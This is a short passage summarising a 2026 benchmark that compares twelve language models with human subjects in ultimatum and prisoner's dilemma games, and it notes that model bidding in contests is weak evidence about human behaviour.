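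*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with earlier results from human subjects. When the models had to propose how to divide a sum of money with someone who could reject the offer, only one matched the human average. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate, none of the models cooperated at a rate within the human range. Until someone compares models and people in contests of different sizes, a change in the models' bids as rivals join is weak evidence of what people would do.
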